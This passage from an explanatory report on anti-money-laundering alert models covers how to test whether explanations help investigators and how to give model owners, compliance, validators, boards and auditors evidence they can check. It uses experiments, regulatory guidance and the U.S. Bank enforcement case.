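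The researchers also counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value, and a wrongly refused sale as a loss of 0.8 times its value. They expressed the total as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments refused | Escalated | Mean time | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79 s | 9.5% |
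| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51 s | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 66 s | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 58 s | 11.6% |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62 s | 9.7% |

The score now improved accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, almost entirely because the analysts refused fewer legitimate payments. They caught about the same share of frauds, and missed frauds are the expensive errors, so the revenue lost hardly changed. The average decision took 28 seconds less. Decision times include ten minutes for every escalated payment, so about 22 of the 28 seconds came from fewer escalations and only about six from faster reviews.

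None of the three explanation methods significantly improved accuracy or revenue compared with the score alone. SHAP added 16 seconds per decision and TreeInterpreter added 14, both significant increases. Placebo explanations made of random features did about as well as real ones. The analysts rated the information in the placebos as much poorer, but this had no clear effect on their decisions.

The analysts' confidence was also a bad guide, and relying on it alone would have made LIME look like a success. They were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone and in 36% with LIME. Yet the LIME arm had the largest loss of revenue, though that loss was not significantly larger.

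Analysts caught a smaller share of frauds in all five arms with explanations, real or placebo, than with the score alone. Each arm contained only about 75 frauds, and the differences for the real methods were not significant. The arms also ran in a fixed order, with the explanations last, so the analysts may have become more willing to approve payments as the experiment went on. Still, a bank that cares most about missed cases should look first at the share of frauds caught in its own test.

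#### Why the conclusions differ

The share of fraud in the samples explains part of the disagreement. When half the payments are fraudulent, the rate of missed frauds affects accuracy as much as the rate of wrongly refused customers, but at 15% fraud it matters much less. If the analysts in the 2021 experiment had kept the same rate for each kind of error on a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data alone and 80% with SHAP, which reverses the order of the two. With the score alone it would have been about 72%, still the lowest, so something else must also have contributed to the disagreement.

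One possible explanation is that the analysts were used to far less fraud than 50%, and the unfamiliar mix of cases may have made their usual judgement and reading of scores less reliable. Chance is another, since each of the two arms had only 200 decisions. In the later experiment, the analysts could also escalate the payments they found hardest, and they had already taken part in a similar test.

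Jesus and colleagues reported that explanations improved accuracy by between 5 and 9 points over the score alone, but that this gain was not significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that the paper attributed a significant gain in accuracy to explanations, which makes the results of the two experiments appear further apart than they are. Neither experiment provides firm evidence that explanations improve on a score, but the later one is the better guide because its cases and costs were closer to the analysts' real work.

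### What newer experiments add

Both experiments are early and depend on the same three people. Many newer experiments have more participants and separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. This separation lets researchers measure over-reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong. Average accuracy can hide over-reliance, because an explanation that makes people follow all advice more often will raise accuracy whenever the advice is mostly right.

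People can over-rely on an output that comes with no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

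Explanations do not reliably correct this. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. With explanations, people followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions became more accurate on average, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photos and its specifications. They followed the advice more often when the two agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An investigator who sees three reasons supporting the same conclusion could make the same mistake, particularly if all three describe the same cash deposits.

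The closest of these experiments to alert review comes from Microsoft, which sells the system it tested. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly divided 167 security analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. The control group saw the emails in random order. The second group saw the emails that the AI agent had classified as malicious before the others, but didn't know that AI was involved. The third group saw the emails in the same order as the second, along with the agent's verdicts and reasons.

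Analysts using the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. Bono attributes 83% of that gain to prioritisation, because analysts could skip the emails the agent had judged harmless, and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. No group saw verdicts without explanations, so the effect of the explanations alone is unknown. For a bank, this suggests that deciding which alerts reach investigators may well save more time than showing them verdicts and explanations.

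Bono also planted errors. When the agent had wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict and reasons missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. When the agent had wrongly flagged a harmless email, the groups did not differ significantly. The analysts checked less carefully when the agent cleared an email, but about as carefully as before when it flagged one. At K's bank, the part of the display most likely to have this effect is the "reason against an alert". A test should therefore include customers who should have been reported even though the display gave a reason against an alert.

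#### When the content of an explanation matters

Other placebo experiments have had mixed results. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solving puzzles scored higher with useful explanations than with placebo ones but were about as satisfied with both, so satisfaction surveys alone would have missed the difference.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn SHAP values from an energy forecast into fluent text. The text did not improve the accuracy of the judges, which were also language models, on any of five tasks. It raised their confidence, but so did placebo texts taken from other cases. When the forecasting model received unusual data, the text made the judges less likely to recognise a forecast as unreliable. These results are weaker evidence about investigators because the judges were not people. They do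 suggest that an alert caused by faulty data, such as cash deposits that the software recorded twice, would be a good test case for people.

Explanations have also clearly helped in some tests. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared types of support on two tasks, using an AI that was right on 60% of the questions in each. On visual puzzles, people were right 25% of the time alone and between 54% and 61% with the AI's answer. Adding an explanation to the answer made no significant difference. But on verbal logic questions, accuracy was 49% with the answer alone and 73% with a language model's explanation. People followed more of the AI's correct answers and reached the right answer more often when the AI was wrong (48% compared with 28%).

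The difference probably comes from what people can check. Someone who has the question and a written argument can look for the step that fails, but a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify. K's alert is somewhere in between, because the investigator can check that there were 31 deposits and that most of last month's were round amounts, but not whether those facts amount to money laundering. This is one argument for linking each reason to its payments. The fraud analysts also wanted explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the data. Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people in each group, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

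An explanation can seem to help people when the advice that comes with it is simply more accurate. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than its diagnosis. But the model was right in 80% of cases when it produced the reasoning and in 75% when it didn't. When the researchers kept only the cases in which it was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. It remains unclear whether the reasoning helped, because that comparison used fewer cases and a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's errors still favoured the reasoning. A bank testing explanations can avoid this problem by using identical scores in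 every arm.

Haag (2026) combined the results of many such studies in a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. On average, people did better with AI support and explanations than with no support, but explanations added little to AI support alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

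### A 90% saving without a control group

Companies that sell explanation software report much larger effects. Deeploy's *Ensuring transparency & good governance in anti-money-laundering and other high-risk applications*, which the UK government published in December 2023, describes the company's work for the Dutch bank bunq. For each case, analysts saw the ten attributes that SHAP ranked highest. According to Deeploy, making the AI explainable cut the time per case by almost 90%.

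The case study has no control group, so it can't show how long the same cases would have taken without the explanations. Deeploy also credits more accurate models with an 80% reduction in the time spent on false positives. If a bank introduces a new model and explanations together, its analysts get different alerts as well as a different screen, and they also gain experience over time. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes. A 90% saving would also leave K's investigator 9 minutes to read the transactions, consult other sources and write up the case. In the follow-up with the fraud analysts, where a comparison was possible, explanations made people slower.

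Banks' own reports can also leave the effect of explanations untested. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singaporean bank OCBC that finds accounts used to pass on stolen money. Analysts confirmed 61% of alerts under the old rules and 89% with a model, and they said that written explanations made the alerts easier to assess. The increase may be good evidence for the model, but the bank did not compare cases with and without the explanations, so the increase doesn't show what they contributed.

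The remedy takes little effort if K's bank plans it before introducing its new display. For the first few months, the bank could show the explanation on a randomly chosen half of the alerts. Both halves would then have the same model, the same investigators and the same kinds of customers.

### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose investigators are right 82% of the time with the score, and the bank wants to know whether the explanation raises this to 85%. At 2,000 alerts a month, that would mean 60 more correct decisions. The bank wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists (the test's power), and no more than a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. The usual approximation for each arm is:

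n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.82 × 0.18 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.03² ≈ 2,400 decisions

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.03 is the difference the bank wants to detect. Because the formula divides by the square of that difference, small effects take many more decisions to detect. Detecting a rise from 82% to 90% would take only about 290 decisions per arm.

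A trial with two arms needs 4,800 decisions, which would take 7,200 hours at 90 minutes each. That would occupy all 20 of K's investigators for almost two and a half months. If the trial used live alerts, they would be doing this work anyway, but senior colleagues would still have to establish the correct answers. The bank could reduce the work by including a higher proportion of cases that deserve a report, but the mix of cases would then be unrealistic, as it was in the 2021 experiment.

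The formula also assumes that every decision is independent, which isn't true when the same people make many of them. An investigator who is careful in one case will probably be careful in the next. If the bank assigns whole investigators to one arm or the other, it has to multiply the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of decisions per investigator and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). With 100 decisions each and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is 1.99, so each arm needs about 4,800 decisions from 48 investigators.

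K's bank has only 20 investigators and can't make up for this by asking them to review more cases. With ten people per arm and the same ρ, even an unlimited number of decisions would provide no more information than 1,000 independent ones.

It is better for every investigator to work in every arm, with a computer assigning the alerts at random. The bank can then compare each investigator's results across arms, using a statistical model that gives each person a separate baseline. The order of the arms also has to vary between investigators. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), a small study of security alerts, participants were more accurate when a tool pointed them to the relevant features, but less accurate with a version that they always saw last. The order affected their performance, so it is hard to judge that version.

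Mixing the arms also has a drawback, because investigators remember what they have seen. After ten explanations that mention round amounts, they may start looking for round amounts on screens without an explanation, which would make the arms look more alike than they are. Assigning arms by week instead of by alert reduces this problem but gives the bank fewer independent comparisons.

### If the bank finds no difference

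A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that an explanation has no effect. In the fraud analysts' follow-up, accuracy was 0.3 points lower with SHAP than with the score alone. With 500 decisions in each arm, the 95% range around that difference runs from about 5 points worse to 4.5 points better. Accounting for only three people having made the decisions would widen it. The experiment makes a large benefit unlikely, but the data are still consistent with the 3-point improvement K's bank is looking for. The bank should report the range, not just "no significant difference".

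The result also applies only to the explanations, cases and people in the test. The fraud analysts reviewed payments the model was uncertain about, while K's investigators see only high scores. The analysts decided in about a minute and received no feedback on their mistakes, although they normally do. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments should test whether people learn to work better with an AI system over time. One analyst expected to become faster after learning to trust the explanations, but another stopped using any that made no sense.

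An explanation that doesn't improve decisions may still have other benefits, which need separate tests. An auditor may need the reasons for an alert two years later, and a new investigator may learn from them what unusual cash deposits look like. In the puzzle experiment, the people with useful explanations did poorly once they had to decide alone, so they had not learned much from them. To test whether explanations help with training, K's bank could train some new investigators with explanations and others without. After three months, it could give both groups a set of alerts without explanations and compare their decisions.

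The bank's decision about the display then depends on how much it slows the work. An extra 16 seconds adds almost a third to a fraud analyst's 51-second decision, which is a good reason to hide the explanation until someone asks for it. For K's investigators, 16 seconds on each of 2,000 alerts adds up to about nine hours a month out of 3,000. The bank could reasonably keep the explanation on the screen for its records, provided the test also showed that it doesn't cause investigators to miss more cases.

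## Explaining the model to internal governance

An explanation of K's alert helps one investigator with one case. The model owner, compliance officers, validator and board at K's bank decide whether to use the model and where to set the threshold. To make those decisions, they need to know about customers no investigator has looked at.

### What the owner can't learn from alerts

The model owner at K's bank is also responsible for the money-laundering risk that the model is meant to reduce. A monthly summary of what the model catches and misses helps the owner decide whether to keep the model, change the threshold or add another control.

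The bank already produces 2,000 explanations a month, one for each alert, but the summary can't use them to show how many customers the model misses, because they only explain high scores and missed customers don't have one. The explanations could look much the same whether the model found nine tenths of the customers it should find or one tenth.

Explaining the lower scores as well doesn't help much. Suppose company L takes part in VAT carousel fraud, in which companies trade goods in a circle across borders and one of them disappears with the tax. An analyst reading L's account would notice that money keeps returning within a day or two to the company it came from. The model has no feature for this pattern, so it adds nothing to L's score of 0.83 and can't appear in the explanation, which lists L's payments abroad instead. The explanation is faithful to the model but omits the reason the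 bank should have reported L.

### Sampling below the threshold

To find customers like L, investigators have to review people who received no alert. The threshold entry in the documentation of K's bank had no estimate for scores below 0.85, so the owner orders a wider sample. In one month, 10,000 customers score between 0.80 and 0.90. The bank draws 500 of them at random, and the investigators conclude that it should have reported 5 of the 500.

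- Share of the sample that the bank should have reported: 5 / 500 = 1%
- Estimated missed customers in the band: 1% of 10,000 = 100
- Precision: 300 / 2,000 = 15%
- Recall, counting only this band: 300 / (300 + 100) = 75%

This estimate is based on only five cases. The 95% range for the share runs from about 0.33% to 2.3%, which means 33 to 232 missed customers and a recall of 90% to 56%. If a simplified review takes half an hour, reviewing the sample takes 250 hours, or 8% of the investigators' monthly hours. Reviewing 2,000 customers would roughly halve the width of the range but take a third of their monthly hours.

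The sample has to be random. Investigators who pick 500 suspicious-looking accounts will probably find more missed cases, but they can't scale the result up to 10,000 customers. Review quality matters too, because if the simplified review overlooks one in three customers who should be reported, the true number missed is nearer 150 and recall is 67%.

The 988,000 customers who score below 0.80 can only lower recall. If one in 10,000 of them deserved a report, the model would miss another 99 and recall would fall to 60%. A random sample of 500 from this group would have a 95% chance of containing none of those 99. The Dutch Banking Association therefore considers simple random sampling impractical for most models that generate alerts, and suggests extrapolating from the scores nearer the threshold. The earlier sample of customers who scored between 0.85 and 0.90 can be used to split the 100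 missed customers into two groups.

| Score | Customers a month | Should be reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 1,100 | 220 | 20% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 900 | 80 | 9% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 1,200 | about 48 | 4% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 8,800 | about 52 | 0.6% |
| Below 0.80 | 988,000 | unknown | unknown |

The share falls steeply, which suggests it is very low below 0.80. The association calls this approach promising but warns that it depends on statistical assumptions. One of these fails when the model has no feature for a customer's behaviour, because a company like L could just as easily score 0.02. The bank can also check the scores of customers it reported for other reasons, such as a tip from branch staff or a question from the police. If most of them scored below 0.80, the model has a blind spot that the table doesn't show.

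The owner can already conclude that studying the five missed cases and improving the model would be better than lowering the threshold to 0.80. The lower threshold would produce 10,000 more alerts and about 100 more reports. The bank would need 100 more investigators, each of whom would find one customer a month to report.

### Compliance: results for each risk

Compliance officers have to judge whether the model does what the bank's policy requires. The policy at K's bank lists the money-laundering risks that monitoring must cover, so the officers need a breakdown of the model's results by risk. They can then decide whether to accept the gaps in the model's coverage or insist on another control.

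The Dutch Banking Association suggests counting the features, alerts and reports for each risk. Developers can use the Shapley contributions to divide each alert among the risks. An alert that is 60% due to payments to a high-risk country and 40% due to cash deposits would count as 0.6 of an alert for the first risk and 0.4 for the second. Analysts have to assign the missed cases themselves, for the reason L's case shows.

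| Risk | Features | Alerts | Reports | Missed cases in the sample of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting cash into small deposits | 14 | 1,150 | 190 | 1 |
| Transfers to high-risk countries | 9 | 600 | 85 | 1 |
| Accounts that pass on stolen money | 6 | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| VAT carousel fraud | 2 | 50 | 5 | 3 |

The model's overall recall is 75%, but it is seriously weak on carousel fraud, where its recall is about 8%. It finds 5 cases, while three missed cases in 500 imply about 60 missed in the band. This estimate rests on very few cases, but even at the favourable end of the 95% range the model would find less than a third of carousel fraud.

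The five reports alone would not have shown this, because carousel fraud might be rare among the bank's customers. A low recall also does not prove a breach of policy, because another control, such as the account managers who know the bank's business customers, may cover the risk. Compliance should ask for evidence that this control has caught something.

Compliance also has to check whether the model treats groups of customers fairly, and single alerts are little help here too. Suppose 150,000 of the customers were born abroad, and this group accounts for 600 alerts and 60 reports. The other 540 alerts affected 0.36% of the group. Among the remaining 850,000 customers, 1,160 alerts didn't lead to a report, or 0.14%. Customers born abroad are therefore more than twice as likely to face an investigation that doesn't lead to a report. Country of birth is not a feature, so no explanation of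 an alert mentions it. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as a real risk in cross-border payments, but someone has to examine and defend it.

### The validator: the same result, and a reason for it

Before approving the model, the validator uses the full technical documentation, the data and the code to check whether someone else can reproduce the results and whether the developers can defend their choices.

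To test the first point, the validator runs version 2.3 on the data saved for the test month and should get the same 2,000 alerts. If 40 differ, the cause may be harmless, such as late corrections to the transactions, but the validator has to find it. The validator should also independently sample and score some customers, recompute their features from the raw payments, and test the explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that small changes in the data can drastically change explanations. If adding €100 to K's deposits changes the main reason for the alert, investigators shouldn't rely on that reason.

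The design is harder to defend. According to the documentation, a much simpler model found 290 customers to report and the chosen model found 300. Suppose both models found the same 260 customers, leaving 40 found only by the chosen model and 30 found only by the simpler one. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap of ten or more about 28% of the time. The validator could reasonably ask the developers to repeat the comparison over six months before the bank accepts a model that is harder to explain.

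Delaying a model's approval also carries risk. *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, published in August 2025 by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks, argues that validators should weigh the risk of using an imperfect model against the risk of missing crime without it. If the old rules led to 200 reports a month and the model leads to 300, six months of further testing would mean 600 fewer reports. The group's members would benefit from lighter reviews, so this isn't neutral advice, but the arithmetic is sound. A validator can approve the model on condition that the developers finish the comparison by a fixed date.

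### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026, SR 26-2), also replaced a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. K's bank is in the EU and doesn't have to follow SR 26-2, but the guidance's account of validation is useful anywhere.

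The regulators divide validation into three parts. For conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. Where theory helps little, as with many machine learning models, they can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. For outcomes analysis, which includes sampling below the threshold, they compare the model's outputs with what happened. Ongoing monitoring tests whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start earlier if it explains the model's limitations to the people concerned and either restricts the model's use or monitors it more closely.

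SR 26-2 also keeps the older idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis of a model by experts. They need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed.

The regulators write only two sentences about documentation. They mention that it helps with continuity, repairing a model, and tracking recommendations, responses and exceptions. They don't list what it should contain, so a bank looking for a template would do better with the Dutch baseline or Annex IV.

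*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (Orrick, 2026) compares the old and new texts. The 2011 guidance covered validators' reporting lines and pay, the duties of boards and a list of tasks for internal audit. The new guidance, SR 26-2, replaces this detail with general principles. The regulators now attribute the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to the organisational structure. SR 26-2 does not replace the 2021 statement's advice on duplicate testing and rapid updates. Regulators also won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank's statement that it follows SR 26-2 is therefore a weak assurance unless the bank also explains what it did.

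A footnote excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The regulators consider both too new and changeable to cover, and leave the controls to each bank's existing risk management. The example model is neither generative nor agentic, so a similar model at a US bank would be covered, but a language model that drafts reports would not. A commentary in American Banker complained that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the concerns themselves. Examiners were nevertheless asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

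In November, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. It uses the term "super intelligence", which a US executive order introduced for what the law had called artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests judging a system by the consequences of a failure, the power the bank gives it and how much human oversight it has. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal texts. The framework creates no new duties for banks, but they can use it to see what an examiner may ask.

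### What the board needs

The board has to know what could go wrong and who answers for it. It decides how much missed crime the bank will tolerate and whether to pay for more staff or a better model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that many regulators expect board members and senior managers to understand models well enough to challenge them. That doesn't require a list of features. A page for the board of K's bank could look like this:

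> The model leads to about 300 reports a month. We estimate that it misses about 100 more customers just below the alert threshold, though the number could be anywhere from 33 to 232. We have no estimate for the 988,000 customers with lower scores. The model probably finds fewer than one in three cases of VAT carousel fraud. The board has two changes to decide on. With 12 more investigators, we could lower the threshold to 0.85 and report about 48 more customers a month. A separate rule for carousel fraud would take three months to build. The model owner recommends building the rule first. The model owner is responsible for missed cases, and the head of compliance for the coverage of each risk. The validator approved version 2.3 on condition that the developers repeat a comparison with a simpler model, which is now two months overdue.

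The page gives the board a choice that involves a trade-off. A manager would be most tempted to delete its last two sentences, but the board needs them to see whether anyone acts on the validator's findings. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists significant changes, exceptions to controls, incidents and the results of independent checks among the items a bank may report internally about AI. The same list would work for an older kind of model.

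### When a sign-off becomes a formality

All these documents can exist even if no one has challenged anything. This happened at U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest in the United States. Its alert system used rules rather than machine learning, but the failures were in governance. According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, the bank capped the number of alerts from at least 2009 until 2014 so that it could employ fewer investigators.

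The bank's staff sampled cases just below the alert limits and concluded in November 2011 that, on average, half of the cases reviewed over the previous year had led to a report. They asked for lower limits, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the sampling instead. At K's bank, by comparison, 4% of cases just below the threshold and 15% of cases above it lead to a report.

In 2008, the OCC found that the bank had not validated the system, and in 2010 it found that the person who had since validated it was not independent. Afterwards, the employee who managed the system wrote the validation reports and asked a colleague to review them. In 2013, staff prepared a presentation for the chief executive that warned about the caps, but the chief compliance officer removed the references to the caps. Another employee kept staff shortages out of the minutes of a meeting, according to the U.S. Attorney's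 Office, Southern District of New York's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*.

When the bank later re-examined six months of transactions, it found 24,179 further alerts and filed 2,121 late reports. Its parent company accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $528 million, and FinCEN's settlement added $70 million. Michael LaFontaine, the former chief operational risk officer, faced a personal penalty of $450,000 (*FinCEN sets $450,000 fine against former U.S. Bank executive over BSA/AML failings*, regreport.info, 2020). FinCEN said that subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps.

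K's bank should reread its threshold entry in light of this case, because the first reason it gives for 0.90 is that 20 investigators can review 2,000 alerts. The Dutch Banking Association accepts capacity as one consideration among several. K's bank has also measured how much crime the threshold misses and put the choice to the board, which U.S. Bank's managers avoided. But it would be safer for the bank to decide first how much missed crime is acceptable and then work out how many investigators it needs.

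A signature doesn't show whether a review was real, but the records around it often do:

- The author of the validation report also runs or built the model.
- The validator received a long file on Tuesday and approved it on Wednesday.
- A test ended soon after it produced bad results.
- A warning in the draft of a board paper is missing from the final version.
- The bank has extended the deadline for the same condition several times.

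The most useful record for judging a validator's work is a list of what each review changed. One approval without changes doesn't show that the review was careless, since the model may have been good. But if a competent validator would ask for changes to half of all models, the chance of them approving 12 in a row without changes is only 1 in 4,096. A manager can also plant an error, such as a precision figure from the wrong month, and see whether the validator reports it.

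It also helps if each signer states what they checked. "Approved" is too vague to verify, whereas "I recomputed the 15% from the March case files and found 300 reports in 2,000 alerts" can be shown to be true or false. Specific sign-offs also reduce duplicate work. The Wolfsberg Group complains that validators, compliance and audit examine the same models from similar angles, which can delay a new model by months. When three departments sign the same general statement, each may also assume that another did the checking.

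### Models bought from a vendor

U.S. Bank had bought its monitoring software, a commercial product called Searchspace, but the bank itself chose the caps and a rule that blocked new alerts on an account for 90 days after the last one. A buyer can document all such choices, its purpose in using the software, and the data it puts in, even if the vendor is secretive.

The buyer can also test much of the model's behavior without seeing its design. Sampling below the threshold works for any model that produces a score. K's bank could also build a simple model for comparison, or run a sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time and watching the score. If a test customer's cash deposits rise from €5,000 to €50,000 and the score hardly moves, the product may be a poor choice for a bank worried about cash. Scoring the same 1,000 saved customer records every month would reveal an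 update that the vendor hadn't announced.

These tests can't show what data the vendor used, how it defined a suspicious customer or why it left something out. The past cases may have come from a bank in another country with different customers and reporting standards. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 UK survey in which half of the financial firms only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties.

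Authorities differ on whether testing from the outside is enough. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the 2011 US guidance let banks adjust how they validate a vendor's model and rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that validation may have to use the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and considers a model unfit for purpose if the buyer doesn't fully understand it. In SR 26-2, the US regulators acknowledge that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but still regard it as sound practice for the buyer to understand the model's design, development data and performance.

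The more permissive view is reasonable for the model owner's question, because a bank can estimate what a model misses without knowing how it works. It is less convincing for the validator, who can't defend design choices that the vendor keeps secret, and for the investigator, who needs the reasons for K's alert. If the vendor lets the bank score altered versions of a customer's record, the bank can calculate Shapley values itself. If the vendor supplies neither the reasons nor a way to compute them, K's bank should look for another product.

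## Giving auditors and supervisors what they can check

Auditors and supervisors need evidence they can test, because they are checking K's bank and can't take its word that an alert was well founded. For a single alert, this evidence is the archived version of the model, K's data at the time, the explanation the investigator saw, and the investigator's decision and reasons.

In mid-2022 the Dutch central bank, DNB, asked the online bank bunq for the complete files of 26 customers, including every alert, bunq's assessment of each alert, and all the customers' transactions over 17 months. At a meeting in July, DNB told bunq that nearly all the files were incomplete. According to DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), its ruling on a later objection by bunq, the files didn't show why alerts had been raised or why staff had dealt with them as they did. bunq sent more information nine days after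 the meeting. But material that a bank compiles after a supervisor asks for it is weaker evidence than a record made at the time, because whoever compiles it already knows what the supervisor is looking for.

### Reconstructing K's alert two years later

Suppose the model scored K on 1 April 2026 and the bank reported K a week later. In April 2028 an auditor picks the case and tries to reproduce it.

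According to the log, version 2.3 gave K a score of 0.97. The bank has retrained the model twice since then. If it kept only the newest version, the auditor can't rerun the one that scored K. Even a file labelled "version 2.3" may be the wrong one, since a developer could have corrected a small error and saved the result under the old name. The bank can guard against this by storing a hash of the model file with every score. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes at all.

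The auditor also needs the version of the software that the model ran on, because a newer release may round numbers or handle missing values differently. A change in K's score from 0.970 to 0.969 hardly matters, but a customer who scored 0.9001 could drop below the alert threshold. The auditor and the bank should agree beforehand how large a difference counts as a failure.

Changes to the data are probably the most common obstacle to reproducing a score. Suppose that on 20 April 2026 the bank reversed one of K's deposits, of €1,500, because a cashier had entered it twice. The database now contains 30 deposits worth €44,700, whereas the investigator saw 31 worth €46,200. An auditor who runs version 2.3 on the present data will get a different score, even though the bank has kept its records correctly. To prevent this, the bank can save the feature values with each score, or record when each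 entry arrived and changed, so that a query can rebuild the account as it stood on 1 April. Saving the feature values is simpler, but the auditor still needs the original payments to check whether the bank calculated the features correctly.

The explanation depends on settings as well as on the model. If K's bank has since switched from comparing customers with all others to comparing them with people in the same occupation, rerunning the method would attribute 67% to cash deposits instead of 82%. The auditor might wrongly conclude that the investigator had seen a false explanation. The bank therefore has to store the text from the investigator's screen together with the reference population, the scale and the feature groups used to produce it. The auditor can then see what the investigator saw and rerun the method with the same settings to test whether it was right.

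The auditor can check K's stored contributions without the model. Added to the typical customer's log-odds of −3.5, the contributions of 5.75 and 1.25 give 3.5, which corresponds to the score of 0.97. A different total would indicate an error, but the check is weak because swapping the two contributions would leave the total unchanged. With the archived model, the auditor can replace K's round amounts with a typical customer's and see whether the score falls to 0.82.

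K's file should record which person made the decision, when and why. The auditor can check a reason based on K's deposits and declared turnover, as long as the bank has not overwritten the 2026 turnover with a newer figure. The auditor cannot check the reasoning if the investigator wrote only "high-risk alert confirmed". The auditor also has to judge the decision by the rules and work instructions of April 2026, when a Dutch bank still had to report "unusual" rather than "suspicious" activity.

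If a bank saved all this only for customers who received an alert, nobody could later reconstruct why the model gave company L, which took part in VAT fraud, a score of only 0.83. Storing the example model's 31 features for 1,000,000 customers every month would take about 3 gigabytes a year, so storage space is not an obstacle. However, the bank would have to justify keeping so much personal data and decide when to delete it.

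### How many alerts to check

Suppose the auditor draws 60 alerts at random from the year's 24,000, and the bank reproduces the stored explanation for every one. The true failure rate could still be about 4.9%. If a share p of all explanations can't be reproduced, the chance of drawing 60 without a failure is (1 − p)^60. The auditor looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

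If the failure rate were higher than 4.9%, a sample of 60 would have had more than a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. Having found none, the auditor can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. But 4.9% of 24,000 alerts a year is still almost 1,200. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without a failure, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%.

| Alerts checked | Failures found | Highest failure rate the auditor can't rule out |
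|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% |

The auditor has to fix the sample size in advance. If the auditor finds a failure among 299 cases and then adds 174 more to reach the sample size in the last row, the bank gets a second chance to pass and the 95% confidence level no longer applies.

A program can recompute the scores of all 24,000 alerts and compare them with the log. The auditor therefore needs a sample mainly for what a person has to judge, such as whether the reason in the file supports the decision.

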